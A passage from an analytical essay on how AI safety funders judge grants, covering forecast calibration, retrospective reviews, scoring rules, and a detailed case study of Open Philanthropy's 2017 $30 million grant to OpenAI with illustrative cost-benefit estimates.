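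The predictions were well calibrated overall, meaning that events that staff thought 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. Events they thought more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were eight of those. The average Brier score was 0.217. This score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if true, 0 if false), so a perfect forecaster would score 0 and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

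So the staff knew roughly how uncertain they were but weren't very good at telling which events would happen. If 10% of a funder's grants are harmful, a grantmaker who writes "10%" beside every grant is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone tell which grants are harmful. Prieto reports that staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes, and that getting better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't would probably take much more time. The extra time seems worthwhile for large or irreversible grants.

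The examples he lists include an 80% chance of wanting to renew a grant and a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the work very good, but none is about whether a grant would do harm. The person who made a prediction also usually scored it, and could give themselves the benefit of the doubt. To avoid this with predictions of harm, a funder could ask three outsiders two years later whether the grant probably raised or lowered risk, and score the prediction by their majority view, though they might be wrong.

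### How much checking funders do

Published reviews of AI safety grants are rare. One is Open Philanthropy's 2017 review of its Future of Life Institute grant. Another, among the more systematic, is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), in which an outsider looked at 23 grants worth $803,650 at least two years after the fund had made them. Sempere searched for each grantee online and judged whether the project had achieved its purpose.

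| Result | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Between 48% and 74% of the grants met or exceeded expectations, depending on how the six unknown cases turned out. One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere noted that nobody knew whether the videos were producing researchers, donors or wider change. Sempere's categories had no place for a project that achieved its purpose but raised risk. He published only two of the individual assessments, because a mistaken one could hurt a grantee's reputation.

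Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, examined how the Long-Term Future Fund made decisions. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it recommended the fund but urged it to record its reasons better and answer applicants faster. It attributed both problems mainly to difficulty keeping up with a large increase in applications. The evaluators spent about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, including planning, and had limited access to information because the fund hadn't prepared for an outside evaluation. They planned to evaluate the fund again, but its managers closed it first. Its successor has agreed to an evaluation, probably in early 2027, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

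The former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that closed in 2025 for lack of money, thinks AI safety funders do far less than traditional foundations. He previously spent five years helping counties choose which homelessness services to fund. Judges there used published scoring rules, which gave, for example, up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as promised. He found no such rules at five large AI safety funders, and almost nobody on their AI safety staff with experience at a traditional philanthropy. Open Philanthropy told him his group didn't clear its "especially high bar" for advocacy organisations, but gave no scores or benchmarks. Several of these funders had turned his group down, which gave him a reason to be harsh, but the rejection letters he published support his complaint about vagueness.

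The Long-Term Future Fund replied that it had too many applications to offer feedback, and most of its grantmakers worked part-time. Another grantmaker feared that advocacy groups would schedule hundreds of useless meetings if funders counted meetings. In a discussion of *Review of past grants*, which questions a $100,000 grant for a video game, a fund manager said that no analysis of work on the long-term future is as rigorous as the analysis by GiveWell, the best-known evaluator of global health charities. The manager said donors who wanted that rigour should give to global health instead.

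The reply about staff time is convincing for small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was about $40,000. If a review took ten researcher-days and cost $10,000, it would cost a quarter as much as that grant, but only 0.1% as much as a $10 million one. Urgency is a good reason to approve grants quickly, but it doesn't explain why nobody checks them two years later. Funders can also pay outsiders to do the checking, which takes little of a grantmaker's time. The head of EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, once suggested paying $2,000 for any review that users of an online forum rated highly, whatever its conclusion.

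Scoring rules would make decisions more consistent, but they could also hide harm. A campaign could earn full marks for meetings, press coverage and laws passed even if the laws raised catastrophic risk. Averaging scores can also hide a manager's concern about harm. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and at one time approved those that averaged more than 2.9. Two scores of +5 and one of −1 would average 3, so the grant would be approved even though one manager expected it to do more harm than good. A funder could send any application with a negative score to another reader, who would look only at the possible harm.

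A funder could reasonably review every grant above $10 million and a random sample of the rest. If it chose which smaller grants to review, it would probably choose ones it remembered as successes. If reviews of only 20 randomly chosen small grants found no sign of harm, the funder could be 95% confident that such signs appear in fewer than about 14% of its small grants.

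## A full example: the 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory a little over a year old. The money was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including making AI more capable. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

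People who worry about AI still disagree about this grant more than about almost any other. Some think it may be the best Open Philanthropy ever made. Others think nobody who worked on it should make decisions about AI safety again.

### What Open Philanthropy expected

Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote at the time that the money would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

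Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a laboratory that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and Google's DeepMind fit this description best. It also thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to influence events far more than any group working only on risk. A partnership might also make safety research more respectable and give safety researchers a good place to work.

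The two organisations had disagreed about openness. OpenAI began by promising to distribute AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought laboratories might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though it expected new ones.

It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was unusually frank, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups, but didn't publish what they thought of the grant.

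The published case for the grant doesn't discuss two possible harms: that $30 million could bring powerful AI closer, and that people could read the grant as an endorsement. Open Philanthropy had worried about the second harm before giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000 in 2016. That grant was a sixtieth of what it recommended for OpenAI a year later.

### How much the money mattered to OpenAI

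The $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced consisted of pledges, not cash. Some people compared the grant with that total and thought that Open Philanthropy had bought a board seat cheaply, for 3%. The table instead uses OpenAI's tax filings, from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, and assumes that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each calendar year.

| Year | Contributions received | Spending | Open Philanthropy's share of contributions |
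|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | – |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | 30% |

Spending fell in 2019 because OpenAI set up a for-profit company that took over most of its work. Over the three years of the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied about 26% of the non-profit's contributions. OpenAI's net assets at the end of 2016 were $2.6 million, enough for less than five weeks at its 2017 rate of spending.

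Critics are therefore right that the grant was a large part of OpenAI's resources. The grant's size doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without it, since OpenAI could have asked its rich founders for more money.

### Objections at the time

The most detailed public criticism came within weeks, in Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. Hoffman argued that DeepMind had once been far enough ahead to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous. A strong competitor would tempt both laboratories to rush, and OpenAI's published results would help others join the race. He thought OpenAI would do harm even if neither laboratory's research led towards superintelligence, because it would draw money, attention, talented people and Karnofsky's time away from groups that worked directly on the problem.

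Some readers pointed out that Facebook and Google Brain already had large research groups, so the field had never been a contest between two laboratories. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go, had probably done more than OpenAI to start a race in Asia. Others thought that researchers would take safety more seriously if a laboratory with impressive results promoted it. These replies weaken the claim that OpenAI created the race, but they don't show that another well-funded competitor was harmless.

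Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, then asked what OpenAI had gained. He thought that if $30 million was trivial to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, namely Open Philanthropy's approval. Donors who followed Open Philanthropy's advice would later see the grant on its list of AI safety work and conclude that OpenAI was a good place to put their own resources. If the sum wasn't trivial, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand a laboratory he believed was raising the risk.

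One reader objected that OpenAI had famous founders and all the talented applicants it wanted, so it didn't need anyone's approval. Another pointed out that $30 million could be a large share of the cash OpenAI actually had. The tax filings support the second reader, so the expansion of OpenAI is the more serious half of Hoffman's dilemma. OpenAI may have valued both the money and the approval.

### What the board seat achieved

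Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 until late 2021, well beyond the three years of the grant. Very little is public about what he did there. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, wrote on an online forum that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz added that legal reasons might limit what anybody could share, and that it is hard to show what one director changed.

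OpenAI did much safety work in those years, including Christiano's research on human feedback. But Christiano and Amodei already worked there before the grant, and OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, so it evidently already had some interest in safety. When OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, the non-profit's board controlled it. Karnofsky was on that board, but nobody has shown that he was responsible for this structure.

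His departure in 2021 followed from the personal ties that Open Philanthropy had disclosed, which had made the partnership easy to arrange in 2017. Loeber reports in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that Karnofsky resigned because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor, with her brother.

Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her as his successor. A reader of his timeline objected that the deal for the seat had expired after three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended her but not appointed her. How much of Toner's work to credit to the grant depends on who is right.

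Three directors left during 2023 and the board didn't replace them. On 17 November, four of the remaining six, Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Toner later said that Altman had offered innocent-sounding explanations for years, until all four "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune (2024)). If her account is accurate, OpenAI's directors had been trying to oversee the company without reliable information, which would have made a board seat worth less than Open Philanthropy hoped.

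Toner's vote may have been decisive, because the board would have split three to three if an ally of Altman had held her seat. If the seat had been empty, the other three members would still have outvoted Altman and Greg Brockman.

Altman returned to OpenAI within days. The company then reorganised its board, and he later rejoined it (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo was still on the board in 2024. By January 2026 other charities were questioning whether the OpenAI Foundation was independent of the company, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

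The directors used their power to remove a chief executive they distrusted, and traders on prediction markets at the time thought he might well stay out. A fair estimate should give the grant's board seat some credit for that chance. It should also count the harm from the failed attempt, which ended with two of the most safety-minded directors off the board.

Some defenders also credited the grant with OpenAI's promise in 2023 to spend a fifth of its computing power on alignment over four years. That is generous, because Karnofsky had left almost two years earlier and the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023. If OpenAI's supply grew fourfold each year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total.

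### What OpenAI would have done without the grant

The best-known account of what would have happened without the grant comes from a forum comment whose writer had gone back over messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. The writer put the chance that OpenAI would not have started at "effectively 0%". The writer thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of the for-profit company. Alternatively, its first donors might have given more.

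Moskovitz wrote the comment. Few people were closer to the negotiations, which makes it better evidence about them, but he paid for the grant, so it is weaker evidence about whether the grant did harm. The 0% also matters less than it may seem to, because OpenAI launched in December 2015, more than a year before the grant. The more important question is how fast it would have grown without the grant.

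A critic on the forum thought the money could still have been crucial. Suppose each $1 million spent on research has an independent 1% chance of producing a result that attracts huge investments. With the $117 million that OpenAI's non-profit received from 2017 to 2019, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.99¹¹⁷, or 69%. Without the $30 million grant, it is 58%. On those figures, the grant raised OpenAI's chance of getting such a result by 11 percentage points.

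Moskovitz rejected the analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and seen it raise money repeatedly on a good story and modest progress. He argued that OpenAI could have raised a smaller sum at a lower valuation, or gone back to its founders. This seems right for a laboratory with such well-known backers, so OpenAI would probably have replaced most of the $30 million.

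Another commenter asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had easier ways to raise money. Moskovitz answered that large early funders often get one, and he remembered Altman extending an invitation with no pressure to accept. But if OpenAI wasn't pressing for the money, Open Philanthropy might have got the seat for much less.

If the first donors would have paid without the grant, it saved them up to $30 million, and its effect depends partly on how they used that money. If OpenAI would have turned to investors earlier, the grant delayed commercial pressure and may have slowed AI progress slightly. Moskovitz hopes it did, and doubts that it sped anything up.

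### People drawn to OpenAI

The grant's effect on who worked at OpenAI may matter more than the money. By getting involved, Open Philanthropy signaled to people worried about AI that OpenAI was a respectable place to work, and some of those who went there worked on making models more capable. One defender of the grant guessed that everyone at OpenAI motivated by this worry had together brought powerful AI between six months and three years closer. The defender also thought that most of them weren't there because of the grant, and that having them inside was probably good on balance.

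That guess is far larger than anything $30 million could plausibly have bought directly. Even 1% of six months is almost two days. But the evidence that the grant influenced anyone's choice of job is anecdotal, and people dispute whether safety-minded staff at an AI company lower risk at all.

### Two estimates

The estimates below use the earlier formula and the same rate of 27.4 risk units per day of lost time. Most of the inputs are invented, but two start from the figures above.

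At its average rate of spending in 2017 and 2018, OpenAI would have spent $30 million in about nine months. If nobody had replaced the money, its research might have been 270 days behind. Powerful AI would have been delayed by much less, because other laboratories would have continued their work. The supporter estimates this delay at 1% of the 270 days, and the critic at 10%. The supporter also thinks the people drawn to OpenAI sped up AI by 180 days and attributes 1% of that to the grant, while the critic attributes 5% of a one-year acceleration to it.

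| Input | Supporter | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction from influence and safety hiring | 600 units | 100 units |
| Share of that reduction that needed the grant | 80% | 50% |
| Acceleration if nobody had replaced the money | 2.7 days | 27 days |
| Share of the money that nobody would have replaced | 10% | 50% |
| Acceleration from people the grant drew in | 1.8 days | 18 days |
| Other harm, such as muted criticism of OpenAI | 10 units | 100 units |

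Supporter: 0.8 × 600 − (0.1 × 2.7 + 1.8) × 27.4 − 10 = 480 − 57 − 10 = +413 units

Critic: 0.5 × 100 − (0.5 × 27 + 18) × 27.4 − 100 = 50 − 863 − 100 = −913 units

To find out which disagreements matter, the supporter can adopt the critic's figures on one subject at a time.

| The supporter accepts the critic's figures for | Net effect (units) |
|---|---|
| Influence and safety hiring | −17 |
| People drawn to OpenAI | −31 |
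| The money | +51 |
| Other harm | +323 |

Three subjects account for over 90% of the gap, in roughly equal shares. People argue most about the money, but on these inputs, conceding that subject alone wouldn't make the supporter's estimate negative. The critic's estimate is more robust, and stays negative even if the critic concedes any two of the four subjects. A funder who thought one of the two sets of inputs must be right would have to be at least 69% confident in the supporter's to make the grant.

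More evidence could still narrow these ranges. OpenAI's early employees could say whether Open Philanthropy's involvement affected their decision to join, and a few dozen honest answers would greatly improve the guess about recruits. OpenAI's letters to donors from 2017 would show who else was ready to pay. The benefit of influence is the hardest to check because the best evidence is in confidential board records.

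### Was it a reasonable decision?

It would be unfair to judge the decision by ChatGPT, the founding of Anthropic or the events of November 2023, which nobody in 2017 could have foreseen. Open Philanthropy's main forecast, that a small laboratory would become one of the most important organisations in AI, was correct, and it deserves credit for that. But the laboratory's importance increases both the benefit and the harm in the estimate, because influence over it is worth more and helping it to grow does more damage.

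Seeking influence at OpenAI was a reasonable aim, but the published analysis was too weak for a grant of this size. It described the benefits at length and left out the two largest harms, which Hoffman identified without inside information. Open Philanthropy may have weighed these harms privately, since it wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". But it published no estimate of harm that outsiders could check later.

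Open Philanthropy could also have used the time and money elsewhere. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. The recipients of those grants might not have been able to spend another $30 million well in 2017, but Open Philanthropy could have kept the money for later years. It could not have done the same with the time Karnofsky spent on roughly 150 visits to OpenAI.

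Whether the grant raised or lowered catastrophic risk is a separate question, and the answer is still unknown. There is little evidence of a lasting benefit, since most of the influence it bought had gone by the end of 2023. There is also little evidence that the money accelerated AI, because OpenAI could probably have raised it elsewhere. If the grant did serious harm, it most likely did so by encouraging people to join OpenAI, an effect nobody has measured.

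### What the people responsible have said since

Karnofsky defended the grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions. His verdict is garbled in the transcript, but he seems to have meant that the grant was one of Open Philanthropy's better ones.

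He apparently gave the interview before FTX collapsed in November 2022, since he still spoke of its founder as a donor. If so, the interview also came before ChatGPT's release and a year before the board dismissed Altman, so his opinion may have changed.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued in July 2025 that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others might copy, trying out policies that governments could later require, and collecting data on what advanced AI can do (80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). His argument resembles the 2017 case for working closely with a frontier company, which is some evidence that he still believes in the approach, but he has a personal interest in its being right.

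Cari Tuna told Forbes India in late 2025 that the couple had backed OpenAI and Anthropic "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money". That answers a suspicion of greed, which was always weak because the donation gave them no shares, but it doesn't address whether the grant raised risk. She also described the "immense competitive pressure" on companies to advance AI as quickly as possible, which is similar to what Hoffman had feared in 2017.

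### What different terms might have changed

Open Philanthropy could have funded only safety research, which OpenAI first asked about, and required OpenAI to spend a minimum total amount on safety so that the grant didn't just free money for other work. A smaller grant would also have looked less like an endorsement of everything else OpenAI did.

Suppose such a grant halved the influence, the recruits and the other harm, and cut the acceleration from the money by 80%. The supporter's estimate would fall from +413 to about +209 units, and the critic's estimated loss would shrink from 913 to about 346. They would still disagree about whether the net effect was positive, but the funder would need to be only 62% confident in the supporter's inputs.

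The choice of director mattered more than Open Philanthropy seems to have realised. A director with no family at OpenAI would have had no reason to resign when the Amodeis left to start a competitor. Open Philanthropy could also have asked for a ten-year right to name the director's successor, instead of relying on OpenAI's goodwill after three years. OpenAI might have refused, but in 2017 it was still small and short of cash, so it had more reason to agree then than it would later.

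Toner's account suggests that a grantmaker should ask for access to information as well as a vote. The agreement could have let directors question staff in private, see safety reports before management edited them, and hire their own lawyers. These rights would have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2017 and would have helped every later director, whoever appointed them.

Threatening to stop payment would have done less. Open Philanthropy could have made each $10 million payment conditional on OpenAI staying a non-profit, but Microsoft invested $1 billion, a hundred times as much, in the new for-profit company in 2019.

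Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership every year, and in more depth after three years. It intended to ask whether OpenAI was significantly reducing risk and whether its own involvement was helping. An agreement letting it publish a summary of the answers, with commercial secrets removed, would have taken almost no extra effort. Other funders could have read that summary before deciding whether to buy influence at an AI company.
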